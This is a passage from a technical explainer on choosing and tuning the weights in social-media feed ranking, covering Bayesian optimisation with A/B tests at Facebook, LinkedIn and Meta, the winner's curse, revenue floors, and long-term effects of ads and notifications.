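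The rule and the formula can produce different relative weights even for two actions that are equally good evidence of value. Suppose likes are ten times as common as replies, and people take either action twice as often on posts they value as on other posts. The rule gives replies ten times the weight of likes. But if the platform estimates both rates by counting actions over the same number of views, value-faithfulness and variance are both about a tenth as large for replies as for likes, so the formula gives the two actions equal weights.

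The formula would match the rule if the predictions for both actions had the same percentage error. The variance for replies would then be a hundredth of that for likes. But percentage errors are usually larger for rare actions, because a model has fewer examples of them to learn from. Equal contributions therefore probably give rare actions too much weight.

### Facebook's five to one

Facebook used an even simpler rule, weighting every emoji reaction five times as heavily as a like. The formula would give these weights only if value-faithfulness divided by variance were the same for "love" and "angry" and five times as high as for a like.

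Choosing an emoji takes extra effort, which is evidence that someone cares about a post, but not that they are glad to have seen it. A flat weight counts every emoji reaction equally, whether or not the person was glad. The user-optimal weights did better in the test on links, which is some evidence that weighting the reactions differently would have helped from the start, though the test relied on "love" and so favoured weights that distinguished between reactions.

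### From estimates to a range worth testing

A platform that surveys people about individual posts can use their answers instead of a stand-in such as "love". It can compare how often people take an action on posts they say they value and on posts they say they don't. If they like 12% of the first group and 4% of the second, likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.08. Engineers can estimate the variance by training the prediction model on several resamples of the data and measuring how much its predictions for the same posts vary.

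These estimates will be rough, especially for rare actions, because even a large survey may include only a handful of them. But they can still rule out many sets of weights. If one action is both less value-faithful and noisier than another, it should have the lower weight for users, whatever the exact numbers, which rules out any set of weights that puts the two in the opposite order.

Because the optimum in the example is flat, the platform would need an enormous test to distinguish a weight of 5 from one of 5.5, which suggests spacing the arms widely for the remaining weights. With the weight on likes fixed, a team could test every combination of three other weights, each at half the formula's value, the value itself and double. That would take 27 arms, or 13.5 million users for a week at 500,000 users per arm. Doing the same for all nine free weights in Twitter's formula would again take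 19,683 arms, so even with a good first guess a team has to choose which weights to vary.

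## Searching for better weights with A/B tests

Even with a good first guess, a team can't run a grid search, which tests every combination of a few values for each weight. Testing three values for each of ten independent weights would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arms. Feng, Daulton and colleagues (2025), in *Experimenting, Fast and Slow*, give 8 to 64 as a common number of arms to run at once. At 64 arms every two weeks, the grid would take 35 years. With twenty weights, it would have about 3.5 billion arms.

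Changing one weight at a time needs far fewer test arms but misses changes that work only in combination. For example, a heavier weight on comments might breach a guardrail by filling feeds with quarrels, and a heavier penalty on predicted hides might achieve little by itself. A team that tested them separately would reject both, even though together they could raise commenting without breaching any guardrail.

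Feng and colleagues, who work at Meta, use a method called Bayesian optimisation instead, and list Google, Lyft, LinkedIn and Pinterest among the other companies that do. It has four steps:

1. Test a first batch of arms spread evenly across the range.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results for each outcome, so that it can predict the outcome for arms nobody has tested.
3. Score the untested arms by how much they might improve on the best arm so far and how likely they are to stay within the guardrails.
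4. Test the arms with the highest scores, add the results to the data and go back to step 2.

Because each round takes so long, a team can rarely afford more than two to four of them.

### Predicting arms nobody has tested

The usual model for step 2 is a Gaussian process. It estimates the effects of any set of weights, with a margin of uncertainty, by assuming that similar weights have similar effects. Facebook (2018) explained that this assumption lets engineers explore the whole range without testing every value. The assumption is reasonable for a feed because a small change in a weight swaps only a few neighbouring posts, and a test averages the effects over a very large number of people.

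The model needs a rule for how similar two arms are. A common one sets the correlation between their true effects at

r = exp(−½ (d/ℓ)²)

where d is the difference between the two values of a weight and ℓ is a length scale that engineers estimate from the data. When arms differ in several weights, the squared terms add up, and each weight has its own ℓ. A large ℓ means that changing the weight has little effect on the outcome.

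In the simplest case, a team has tested one arm and measured a change of y in the outcome, with a standard error of η. If true effects across the range typically vary by τ, the model predicts for any other arm

estimate = r × y × τ²/(τ² + η²)

standard deviation = √(τ² − r² × τ⁴/(τ² + η²))

In an example with invented numbers, a comment weight of 15 raised the objective by 0.6% in a test, with a standard error of 0.3%. Here τ is 1% and ℓ is 5.

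| Comment weight | Correlation with the tested arm | Estimated change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | +0.55% | 0.29% |
| 20 | 0.61 | +0.33% | 0.81% |
| 25 | 0.14 | +0.07% | 0.99% |
| 35 | almost 0 | 0.00% | 1.00% |

The one test provides useful information about a weight of 20 but almost none about 35. Even at 15, the estimate is lower than the measured 0.6%, because a large measured effect is usually partly luck. With more tested arms, the calculation is the same but uses matrices.

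Engineers can check the model by leaving out one tested arm, fitting the model to the others and comparing its prediction for that arm with the real result. In *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, Letham and Bakshy (2019) did this for a 64-arm test that varied nine parameters of Facebook's value model, and the predictions were accurate.

### Choosing the next arms

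Letham and Bakshy write the team's problem as

maximise f(x) subject to c₁(x) ≥ 0, …, c_J(x) ≥ 0

Here x is the whole list of weights, f(x) is the objective metric when the feed uses those weights, and each c is the distance between one guardrail and its limit. Suppose the best tested arm that respects every guardrail has an objective of f*. The improvement from a new arm is then

I(x) = max(0, f(x) − f*) if every c(x) ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

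Nobody knows f(x) or c(x) before testing the arm, but the model gives a bell-shaped range of likely values for each. The average of max(0, f(x) − f*) over that range is the expected improvement. If the model's estimate is μ and its standard deviation is σ, then

expected improvement = σ × [zΦ(z) + φ(z)], where z = (μ − f*)/σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. An arm's score is its expected improvement multiplied by the probability that it meets each guardrail.

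In the table, the best arm so far has raised the objective by 0.4%, and the guardrail is a maximum drop of 0.5% in sessions.

| Untested arm | Objective (estimate ± standard deviation) | Sessions (estimate ± standard deviation) | Expected improvement | Chance of meeting the guardrail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the best arm | +0.5% ± 0.1 | −0.2% ± 0.15 | 0.108 | 98% | 0.106 |
| Far from any tested arm | +0.3% ± 0.5 | −0.2% ± 0.4 | 0.153 | 77% | 0.119 |
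| Heavy weight on comments | +0.9% ± 0.2 | −0.8% ± 0.2 | 0.500 | 7% | 0.033 |

The second arm has the highest score, although its predicted result is worse than that of the best arm so far. Its effect is so uncertain that it could be much better, and testing it would also improve the predictions for nearby weights. The third arm would probably raise the objective most but would almost certainly reduce sessions too much.

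The formula assumes that the team knows f*, but every test result includes noise, so the team can only estimate it. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, write that measurement error in tests of ranking systems is about as large as the effects. A common shortcut is to treat the model's estimate for the best arm as exact. In their simulations, this produced clusters of new arms around a few that had looked good but might not have met the guardrails.

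Letham and colleagues instead draw many possible sets of true values for all the tested arms, each consistent with the noisy results. In one draw, the arm measured at +0.4% might be at +0.1%, and another arm might be the best at +0.3%. In another, the arm that measured best might breach a guardrail. For each draw, they score a new arm as if the drawn values were exact, then average the scores across draws. They compared this method with the shortcut and two other methods on four artificial problems, repeating each search 100 times. Their method did best on three and tied for best on the fourth.

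### Facebook's published searches

Letham and colleagues also used the method on a live system at Facebook, where they tuned six parameters of an indexer rather than ranking weights. The indexer gathers items and decides which ones reach the ranking model. A first batch of 31 arms covered the range evenly. There was a strong tradeoff between the objective and the guardrail, so arms that raised one usually lowered the other. They then used the method to choose three more arms, all close to the guardrail's limit. One of these met the guardrail and beat both the current settings and every arm in the first batch.

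By 2019, Facebook was applying Bayesian optimisation to the value model of its News Feed. Letham and Bakshy describe searches over 10 to 20 parameters, with three to five guardrails. They give "a measure of meaningful interactions" as an example of what a team might maximise, citing Mosseri's 2018 announcement. They don't name the objectives of the searches they report, so the paper shows that Facebook could use this method to tune the feed for meaningful social interaction, but not how often it did.

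With so many parameters, Facebook couldn't run enough arms to fit an accurate model. Letham and Bakshy looked at 11 searches, each of which tested 20 arms on real users and measured nine outcomes. For most of the 99 outcomes across all the searches, a model fitted to the 20 arms predicted little better than the average of the results. They write that they would normally abandon a search at that point.

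Their solution was a simulator that replays real visits to the feed with different weights, records which posts people would have seen, and adds up the existing models' predictions of what they would have done. If the predicted chances of a comment on the posts add up to 3 under the old weights and 3.3 under the new ones, the simulated change in comments is +10%. The simulator can test a hundred arms at once without affecting any users.

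The simulator's results rose and fell with the real ones, but it exaggerated the effects of changing the weights, and the gap grew as the tested weights moved further from the current ones. Letham and Bakshy think this is mostly because people have limited time and attention. Someone who stops to write one comment may not reach the next post, but the simulator adds up the chances for both. The size of the exaggeration also differed from search to search, so they couldn't use the same correction for all of them.

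They therefore used a Gaussian process that treats real and simulated results as two related outcomes and learns from arms tested each way how closely the two agree. When they added 100 simulated arms to the 20 real ones, predictions of the real results became useful for most of the 99 outcomes and did not get worse for any.

A result that Letham and Bakshy take from earlier theory limits how much a simulator can help. If ρ is the correlation between real and simulated effects, then

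remaining variance ≥ ρ² × V₁ + (1 − ρ²) × V₀

V₀ is the variance of the predictions with real tests alone, and V₁ is what it would be if simulated tests were as good as real ones. Unlimited simulation can reduce V₁ to zero but doesn't affect the second term. With a correlation of 0.8, at least 36% of the variance remains, so the margin of error can shrink by at most 40%.

In one search, Letham and Bakshy tuned 13 parameters under three guardrails. They started with 20 arms on real users and 100 in the simulator. In each of two further rounds, they used the model to choose 30 arms, ran them all in the simulator, and tested about ten on real users, for a total of 40 real arms and 160 simulated ones. Most of the first 20 real arms breached a guardrail, and none of the rest beat the current weights, which staff had already tuned by hand. Both later rounds found arms that were significantly better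 and stayed within the guardrails. Four other searches, with 40 to 50 real arms each, also succeeded.

Letham and Bakshy call these searches typical of "a collection of successful optimizations", so these results don't show how often a search fails. A drawback of the first round was that most of the people in it spent the test with a feed that the company's own guardrails ruled out.

### LinkedIn's search inside the live feed

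LinkedIn published a system in 2018 that has no fixed arms. The Morning Paper's *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (2018), a summary of the company's paper, lists the three metrics it balanced:

- Viral actions: the share of feed visits in which a member liked, commented on or shared something.
- Engaged feed sessions: the share of all visits in which a member was active on the feed.
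- Job applies: the share of visits in which a member applied for a job that the feed recommended.

The system maximised viral actions without letting either of the other two metrics fall by more than 1%. The weight on viral actions could stay fixed, so the system only had to find the weights on the other two predictions.

The system chose weights by Thompson sampling rather than by calculating expected improvement. It drew one possible version of the whole curve relating weights to results, and used the weights at its peak. Over many draws, the weights most likely to be the best came up most often. Each member's feed used one draw, which the system tied to the member's account number so that the feed didn't change with every refresh. The system updated the model with new results every hour, so as evidence built up, more members got weights close to the best ones.

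This method can settle too early on weights that are only better than their neighbours. *Adaptive Rate of Convergence of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Process Optimization* (2017), a theoretical paper that takes a social feed as its motivating example, describes this risk when results are noisy. To avoid it, LinkedIn picked some weights completely at random throughout the search. In one illustration, the search seemed to be settling after 15 steps. A single random pick then revealed a better region, and the search had settled there by step 30.

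LinkedIn compared the weights the system found in 36 hours with the best weights engineers had found by hand in seven days. Its researchers reported that the system's weights gave better trade-offs and wrote that they had "completely eliminated the laborious manual tuning". But a 36-hour search misses most of the week, and people probably apply for jobs more on some days than on others.

Manual tuning also continued elsewhere in the company. In *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn's Feed Ranking* (KDnuggets, 2020), LinkedIn engineers wrote that staff had been balancing reactions, comments and later effects by hand, a process the engineers called "very inefficient". The 2018 system mixed items such as posts, jobs and advertisements, so the two accounts may concern different layers of the feed.

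### Long effects from short tests

According to Facebook's *Bayesian optimization for tuning online systems with A/B tests* (2018), each test may take a week or longer. Four rounds of two weeks would take two months. Cutting each test to a few days is risky because early effects can mislead. People may try something only because it is new (a novelty effect), or need time to get used to a change. Frequent users also enter a test sooner, so the first days of data mostly reflect their behavior. When Feng and colleagues tuned a system at Meta that gathers candidates for ranking, the best of the three test arms they show on day 1 was no longer the best a week later.

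Their solution, the fast-and-slow design, runs two experiments side by side on separate groups of users. In the slow experiment, a range of arms runs unchanged for about two weeks. In the fast one, each set of arms runs for only a few days before the model picks the next set. At each change, the system randomly reassigns users in the fast experiment to the new arms, so that the after-effects of earlier arms are spread evenly across them.

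A Gaussian process learns from both experiments how early effects relate to later ones, and predicts the two-week effect of arms that ran for only two days. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a single setting from 0 to 1, where the short-term outcome is highest at about 0.15 and the long-term outcome at about 0.6. A search using only short tests would settle near 0.15. A few long tests are enough to show that the early results are misleading, and many short ones then help locate the long-term peak.

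The whole search takes as long as one slow test. Feng and colleagues report that the system reduced the time needed by over 60% in real use and leads to more than 30 major launches a year across Meta.

They also tested the design on two simulations, with seven and ten parameters, built from real experiments with Instagram's value model. Over 20 days and with the same number of arms, the fast-and-slow design found better weights than a series of two-day tests. Because effects in the simulations changed over time, a method that measured only the first two days was bound to do poorly. A comparison with fewer but longer tests would have been a harder test of the design.

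Meta has since shortened the fast tests to as little as four hours. People use the feed differently at breakfast and at midnight, so for these shorter tests the model also has to estimate how effects vary with the time of day. Including this variation improved the fit of the model's predictions for 12 of 14 engagement metrics, but the average error fell for only six.

Even the slow experiment is too short to measure some effects on a feed. A model that learns from two-week results would probably have recommended removing Facebook's quality signals, whose benefits appeared only in the long run.

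### Fewer changes for the same gain

A search over many weights usually recommends changing nearly all of them, including some that hardly matter. Even if a weight has no effect on the objective, the expected improvement may be slightly higher at one end of its range, so the search chooses that end. *BONSAI* (Daulton, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes it hard to tell real improvements from accidental changes. Staff also have to check every changed setting for side effects that none of the guardrails measure.

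BONSAI adds a step between choosing an arm and testing it. The system tries returning each changed weight to its current value, keeps the reset that lowers the arm's score least, and repeats this until any further reset would lower the score too much. In the main experiments, the limit was 20% of the arm's advantage in score over the arms already tested.

For example, suppose an arm changes five weights and its score is 0.100 higher than that of any tested arm, so the resets are allowed to lower the score by up to 0.020 in total. Resetting the weight on profile visits lowers it by 0.001, resetting link clicks as well brings the total reduction to 0.006, and resetting photo views brings it to 0.018. The reset with the next smallest reduction would bring the total to 0.045, so the process stops. The team tests an arm with two changes instead of five.

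One benchmark came from real A/B tests of a ranking system with ten parameters. The search had to map the Pareto frontier between two engagement metrics, meaning the sets of weights for which neither metric could rise without the other falling, rather than maximise one metric under a guardrail. In all 20 runs, BONSAI achieved at least 80% of the best average gain of any method, and it took no longer than an ordinary search to choose each arm. On an unrelated problem, the design of a display with 146 settings, it found excellent solutions that changed fewer than 60 settings on average.

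The method counts how many weights change but not by how much, so doubling the weight on comments counts the same as raising it by 1%. It also measures simplicity against the current weights, but staying close to those isn't an advantage if they are bad.

### Weights that differ between people

All of these searches look for one set of weights that works best on average, but a heavy commenter and someone who only reads might be better off with different weights. Some platforms already use hand-written rules to vary weights or limits. X raises the weight on replies between people who follow each other, and Pinterest treated quick closes differently for less active users.

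A search could learn weights that vary from person to person. Letham and colleagues suggest this approach for video uploads, where the best settings depend on the speed of a person's connection. The model takes that speed as another input, and the search looks for a rule that chooses settings based on it. A feed could use how often someone visits, for example, to choose weights in the same way.

The difficulty is again the number of arms. Choosing ten weights for each of three groups of users means finding 30 numbers, more than in any of Facebook's published searches. Each group also has fewer people. A group with a quarter of the users has twice the standard error, so a test can detect only larger differences between it and the other groups.

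Reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour through trial and error, could in theory learn weights for each person. Feng and colleagues write that it often needs thousands to millions of trials and hasn't yet outperformed Bayesian optimisation at tuning online systems. None of the leading entries in a 2020 contest for optimisation methods used it.

Much of the recent progress in personalisation has been in predicting engagement. According to PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking*, LinkedIn's feed used to score each post independently, and now uses a model that processes more than 1,000 of a member's past interactions in order. Such a model may predict much better who will comment on what, but it doesn't determine how much weight a comment should get.

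### Lucky winners

The more arms a team tests, the more likely it is that the best result is partly luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose a team tests 40 arms, none of which is truly better or worse than the current weights, and each result has a standard error of 0.2%. On average, the best of the 40 will appear to raise the objective by 0.43%. There is a 64% chance that at least one arm will look significantly better by the usual standard of 1.96 standard errors.

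The winner's measured gain is still exaggerated when some arms really are better. If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1%, the best of 40 arms will measure about +0.48% on average, but its true effect will be only about +0.10%. A company that adds up the measured gains from a year of such launches will overestimate the improvement to its feed by a factor of nearly five.

A Gaussian process corrects for some of this. It lowers the estimate for an arm that did much better than its neighbours, as it did for the single arm in the earlier example. But the size of the correction depends on τ and ℓ, which the model estimates from the same few dozen noisy results. A safer check is to run the winner again on new users. The repeat test needs only two arms, and its estimate is not inflated because the luck in the first test doesn't carry over.

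Guardrails have the same problem. An arm whose true effect is exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of appearing to meet it, and a search tends to propose arms near the limits. Letham and colleagues describe one rule that considers only arms with a probability of at least, for example, 95% of meeting each guardrail, and another that multiplies each arm's estimated gain over a fixed baseline by its chance of meeting the guardrails. They add that teams often prefer to choose the final arm themselves, because they may have to use it for a long time.

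### When the search finds a flaw in the metric

A search protects only the outcomes that someone has entered as objectives or guardrails. Feng and colleagues say that first-time users of Meta's system commonly leave out some of the guardrails they need. In their example, an engineer wants to maximise the quality of uploaded videos. The search may set every upload to high quality, even on slow connections, causing many uploads to fail.

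MSI has many such openings. In the earlier example, a quarrel between strangers earned 360 points and a friend's photo earned 190. Weights that lead to 100 more quarrels add 36,000 points, while weights that lead to 150 more photos like that one add 28,500. If the objective is total points and no guardrail measures hostility, the search will select the weights that produce more quarrels.

An engineer who tunes the weights by hand works from the same totals and could make the same mistake. But people usually change a few weights at a time in small steps, so they are likely to stop near the old weights. A search changes ten or twenty at once and goes as far as the guardrails allow. In the 13-parameter search at Facebook, Letham and Bakshy attribute the gains of the last round to arms that came closer to the limits. If unmeasured harm grows along with the objective, a search will increase it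 faster too. It is unknown whether this happened with MSI, because Letham and Bakshy don't name the objectives.

On the other hand, a team has to write down its guardrails before starting a search, while someone adjusting weights by hand can put this off. The risk is greater when nobody reviews the test arms during the search. At Meta, a person often reviews each new batch and reconsiders the trade-offs when fast tests last a few days, but the whole process is automatic when they last a few hours.

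BONSAI undoes changes that add little to the objective, which should remove many accidental side effects. But it keeps changes that exploit a flaw in the metric, because those add a lot to the objective.

Feng and colleagues also advise against objectives that are many steps removed from the setting being tuned, because these are noisier. For example, they recommend that an engineer who manages a phone's temporary storage measure how often the app finds what it needs there, rather than the number of daily users. For ranking weights, the closest outcomes are likes and comments, and wellbeing is one of the most distant. Following this advice makes a search more precise but also more dependent on a proxy.

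Teams could add survey answers as a guardrail. Each arm would need fewer answers than in an ordinary A/B test because the model combines evidence from neighbouring arms, but a survey would still be among the noisiest guardrails.

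## Keeping revenue above a floor

An automated search keeps changing the weights until it reaches a guardrail, so where the guardrail is set partly determines which feed people get. For a company that sells advertising, the most important guardrail is usually revenue. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a guide by 16 specialists in ranking systems, points out that when people use a feed more, they see more advertisements and also produce data that helps the company target them. A company that wants a healthier feed therefore has to decide how much revenue it would give up and how to tell whether a change stays within that limit.

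### How a ranking weight affects revenue

A platform earns nothing directly from a like or a comment. Advertisers pay to appear between the posts, so a ranking weight affects revenue through how often people visit, how long they stay and what advertisers will pay to reach them:

ad revenue = users × visits per user × ads seen per visit × price per ad

Suppose a lower weight on predicted viewing time cuts the ads seen per visit by 2%, but people visit 0.5% more often and advertisers pay 1% more per ad because viewers are more attentive. Revenue then falls by only about 0.5% (0.98 × 1.005 × 1.01 ≈ 0.995). An estimate based only on ads seen per visit would have put the loss at 2%.

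Facebook's results for the last quarter of 2017 show that ad revenue can grow while time on the site falls, if ad prices rise enough. Facebook's earnings release (2018) said that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had reduced time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. Zuckerberg put the drop at about 5%, according to a transcript of the *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*. These figures imply that the 1.4 billion daily users had been spending about 43 minutes a day on Facebook and now spent two minutes less. Ad revenue still rose by 48% from a year earlier, to $12.8 billion. The number of ads shown grew by only 4%, but the average price rose by 43%, which together account for the increase in revenue (1.04 × 1.43 ≈ 1.49).

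The lost time may still have reduced Facebook's revenue, because the comparison with 2016 also reflects everything else that changed in a year. If the lost hours would have carried the usual number of ads at the usual price, Facebook gave up about $670 million in the quarter. The true figure is probably lower. Zuckerberg argued that people will sit through an ad to see something they care about but will skip a viral video they have merely come across. He was speaking to investors, though, and had reason to reassure them.

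Facebook also lost 700,000 daily users in the United States and Canada, which its finance chief, David Wehner, partly attributed to the quality changes. This was the first such fall in the company's history, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*. All of this happened before the MSI ranking announced in January 2018 could have had much effect.

An A/B test measures visits and ads seen much better than it measures ad prices. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) points out that experiments that randomise users are not suited to measuring how advertisers react. If both arms sell to the same advertisers, a change in their bids can affect both arms and so not show up in the difference between them.

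### A floor, a weighted sum or a frontier

Suppose a team has tested three arms, with these invented results:

| Arm | Change in the wellbeing proxy | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8% | −0.2% |
| B | +1.5% | −0.9% |
| C | +2.4% | −2.5% |

With a hard floor, the team picks the arm with the highest proxy among those whose revenue loss stays within a set limit. If the limit is 1%, the margin LinkedIn used for its two guardrails, the team picks B. The rule is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to put a value on wellbeing. But it ignores a loss of 0.99% and rules out a loss of 1.01%, regardless of what each arm would achieve.

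Chen, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Click-Through Rate*, study this kind of rule with the roles reversed. A web page has to choose which links to show so as to earn the most revenue while attracting at least a set number of clicks:

maximise x · g subject to x · a ≥ h

Here x lists the probability of showing each link, g lists the average revenue from each, a lists the chance of a click on each, and h is the floor. Because x contains probabilities, the best policy can be a mixture. A feed team could also mix policies by giving 94% of users the weights from B and 6% the weights from C. Average revenue would then fall by just under 1%, and the proxy would rise by 1.55% instead of 1.5%.

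Chen and colleagues decide whether a floor has been breached by adding up clicks over the whole run and comparing the total with the floor, so a good week can make up for a bad one. A company that applies its revenue floor to each test separately has a stricter rule.

With a weighted sum, the company sets an exchange rate, λ, and picks the arm with the highest value of

λ × change in proxy + change in revenue

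If it would give up 0.5% of revenue for each 1% gain in the proxy, λ is 0.5 and A has the highest score, at 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. At λ = 1.5, B has the highest score, at 1.35. At λ = 2, C has the highest score, at 2.3.

The team can also work out the Pareto frontier and let managers choose an arm from it. All three arms are on the frontier, because none is better than another on both outcomes. An arm with +0.7% on the proxy and −0.5% on revenue would be off the frontier, because A is better on both.

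Removing such arms is enough to decide some real cases. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020. Over three months, their time on the site fell by 20% on average, and the share of what they saw that came from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%. The chronological feed was worse on both measures than Facebook's usual ranking, which already took account of quality, so Facebook didn't need an exchange rate between them to reject it.

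### The price of a better feed

The price of raising the proxy is the revenue lost between neighbouring arms divided by the proxy gained.

| Step | Proxy gained (points) | Revenue lost (points) | Revenue lost per point of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights to A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| A to B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| B to C | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.78 |

B costs an average of 0.9/1.5 = 0.60 points of revenue per point of the proxy, but the step from A to B costs four times as much per point as the step to A. A company that chooses B implicitly values a point of the proxy at between 1.00 and 1.78 points of revenue. With Facebook's 2017 revenue of $40.7 billion, moving from A to B would cost about $285 million a year, or 13 cents per monthly user.

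A weighted sum can miss some arms on the frontier. Suppose a fourth arm, D, raises the proxy by 1.9% and lowers revenue by 1.8%. No other arm beats it on both outcomes. But D scores higher than B only if λ is above 2.25, and higher than C only if λ is below 1.4, so no λ gives D the highest score. A company with a hard floor of −2% on revenue change would choose D. This matters less for a company willing to mix arms, because giving some users B and others C can achieve the same proxy gain as D while losing less revenue.

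All these prices are for the proxy, and the price of wellbeing also depends on how much wellbeing each point of the proxy brings, which is usually unknown. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare those who had the MSI ranking with a holdout group that had kept the old one for six months. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports no difference in general wellbeing. If the two groups were the same size, the survey could reliably detect only effects of about 0.018 standard deviations or more. A smaller benefit may have existed, but nobody could use that result to calculate the price of a unit of wellbeing.

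### How learned weights follow the goal

A shopping site provides an unusually clear example of how the choice of goal affects the weights. On Taobao, which belongs to Alibaba, the search engine ranks products by combining predictions such as the chance of a click and the chance of a purchase above a certain price. Zhang and colleagues built a system that learns weights on 17 of these predictions in three steps:

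1. One model proposes weights for each search, which add up to 1, and uses them to score the products.
2. A second model, trained on past records, estimates how much a customer will spend over four days from the average score of the products that customer saw.
3. The system asks the second model how much spending would rise if that average were 5% higher, and adjusts the weights to make the rise as large as possible.

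The researchers then changed the goal and kept everything else the same.

| Goal over four days | Average weight on a click | Average weight on a purchase above 1,000, given a click |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clicks | 0.999 | 0 |
| Number of purchases | 0.531 | 0 |
| Value of sales | 0.404 | 0.205 |
| Purchases plus 0.1 × value of sales | 0.407 | 0.187 |

The system put almost all the weight on clicks when the goal was clicks, and a fifth of it on expensive purchases when the goal was sales. The last row is a weighted sum, and a person had to choose the exchange rate of 0.1. The weight on clicks was lower when the goal was one day of sales (0.331) than when it was four days, perhaps because browsing leads to purchases later in the week.

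In a 41-day A/B test, the learned score raised the value of sales by 0.36% compared with a conventional prediction of sales value. It also raised the number of purchases by 0.12%, so the gain didn't come from selling fewer, more expensive items.

This method would be harder for a feed team to use. A purchase brings in revenue and is also some evidence that the customer wanted the product, so the company's goal and the customer's overlap. On a feed, the advertiser pays, and the reader may get nothing from spending more time there. The method also learns from past records, and Zhang and colleagues warn that unrecorded differences between customers could bias its estimates.

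### When the estimate is close to the floor

So far, the example has treated the measured revenue changes as exact. Suppose instead that each has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The last column assumes that all effect sizes were equally plausible before the test.

| Arm | Estimated change in revenue | 95% confidence interval | Chance that the true loss is under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2% | −0.8% to +0.4% | 99.6% |
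| B | −0.9% | −1.5% to −0.3% | 63% |
| C | −2.5% | −3.1% to −1.9% | almost 0 |

B is the better choice on the point estimates, but it has a more than one-in-three chance of pushing revenue below the floor. If the company requires the whole interval to lie above −1%, only A passes.

A larger test would help, but revenue varies widely between users. If its standard deviation across users is three times the average, a standard error of 0.3 points takes two million users per arm. Keeping B's interval above the floor would require a standard error of 0.05 points, which takes about 69 million users per arm. Even then, an arm with a true loss of 0.9% would pass only half the time. For it to pass 80% of the time, the test would need about 141 million users per arm.

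The strict rule therefore lowers the loss that a company will accept. With a standard error of 0.3 points, an arm passes only if its estimated loss is no more than about 0.4%. A set of weights partway between A and B might lose that much and raise the proxy by about 1.0%. Compared with B, the company gives up half a point of improvement in the proxy only because it can't measure revenue precisely enough. Applying the limit to the estimate alone avoids this, but some arms that pass will lose more than the company intended to allow.

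The prices are uncertain too. The revenue difference between A and B is 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.3. Even if the team knew the proxy gain exactly, the price of a point of that gain could be from 0.16 to 1.84. A manager who rejects B because the price is 1.00 rather than 0.80 is relying on a difference that the test can't detect.

A floor for each test also doesn't limit the total loss. *Better Feeds* estimates that platforms might change their ranking algorithms dozens or hundreds of times a year. Ten launches that each lose 0.9% reduce revenue by 8.6%, even though each one stays within a 1% limit. Companies can detect this by comparing users who received all the year's changes with a holdout group that received none. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* describes such comparisons, over six to twelve months, as a common way to set goals for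 teams.

### Losses that appear after the test

A change can also pass a short test and lose money later. Hohnhold and colleagues studied this at Google, where people who see many poor ads in search results gradually learn to ignore ads. Running a test for longer didn't isolate the effect, because seasons and system updates changed the direct effect of the ads by more than the slow change in behaviour the researchers wanted to measure.

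Google gave both groups the same ads once the test was over, so any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what the groups had experienced before. But this gave no results until the end of a test that could last months. Google therefore added a group, drawn afresh each day from people who normally saw the standard ads, and showed it the same ads as the long-term test group for that day. Comparing the two showed how much the long-term group's habits had changed so far.

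Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve of roughly this form:

change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

L is the eventual change, and τ sets its speed. In an invented example, a site whose advertisers pay per click shows 10% more ads. Clicks per ad drop by 3% at once because the extra ads are less relevant. People then slowly lose interest in ads, with L = −9% and τ = 60 days.

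| Days since the change | Learned change in clicking | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +6.7% |
| 14 | −1.9% | +4.7% |
| 72 | −6.3% | 0 |
| 180 | −8.6% | −2.4% |
| In the long run | −9.0% | −2.9% |

A two-week test would report a healthy gain from a change that starts to lose money after ten weeks.

Google acted on its findings by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for both users and the business. In its abstract, the underlying paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), attributes the learning to how relevant the ads people had seen or clicked were and how good the pages behind them were. Each study took about three months, so the team had very few to use in building a model that predicts long-run effects.

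Poor ads can also keep people away from a site. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* used three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, with data on 10 million people. Those who saw intrusive ads visited, searched and clicked up to 6% less, and the effect lasted more than sixty days.

These numbers may not carry over to a feed, because search users come looking for something, but the method should. After testing new ranking weights, a platform could return the test and control groups to the same feed for a few weeks and check which group visits more.

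### Losses that disappear after the test

Facebook found the opposite pattern with notifications. A post by its data scientists, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), describes a group of users who received only the few notifications judged most relevant. One way to choose them was to predict which would earn five out of five in a survey. These users visited Facebook less at first, but the team suspected that happier users would eventually come back more often, so it kept the experiment going for a year. Visits slowly recovered and ended up higher than among people who received the usual number of notifications. A two-week test with a strict limit on lost visits would have ended the experiment before visits recovered.

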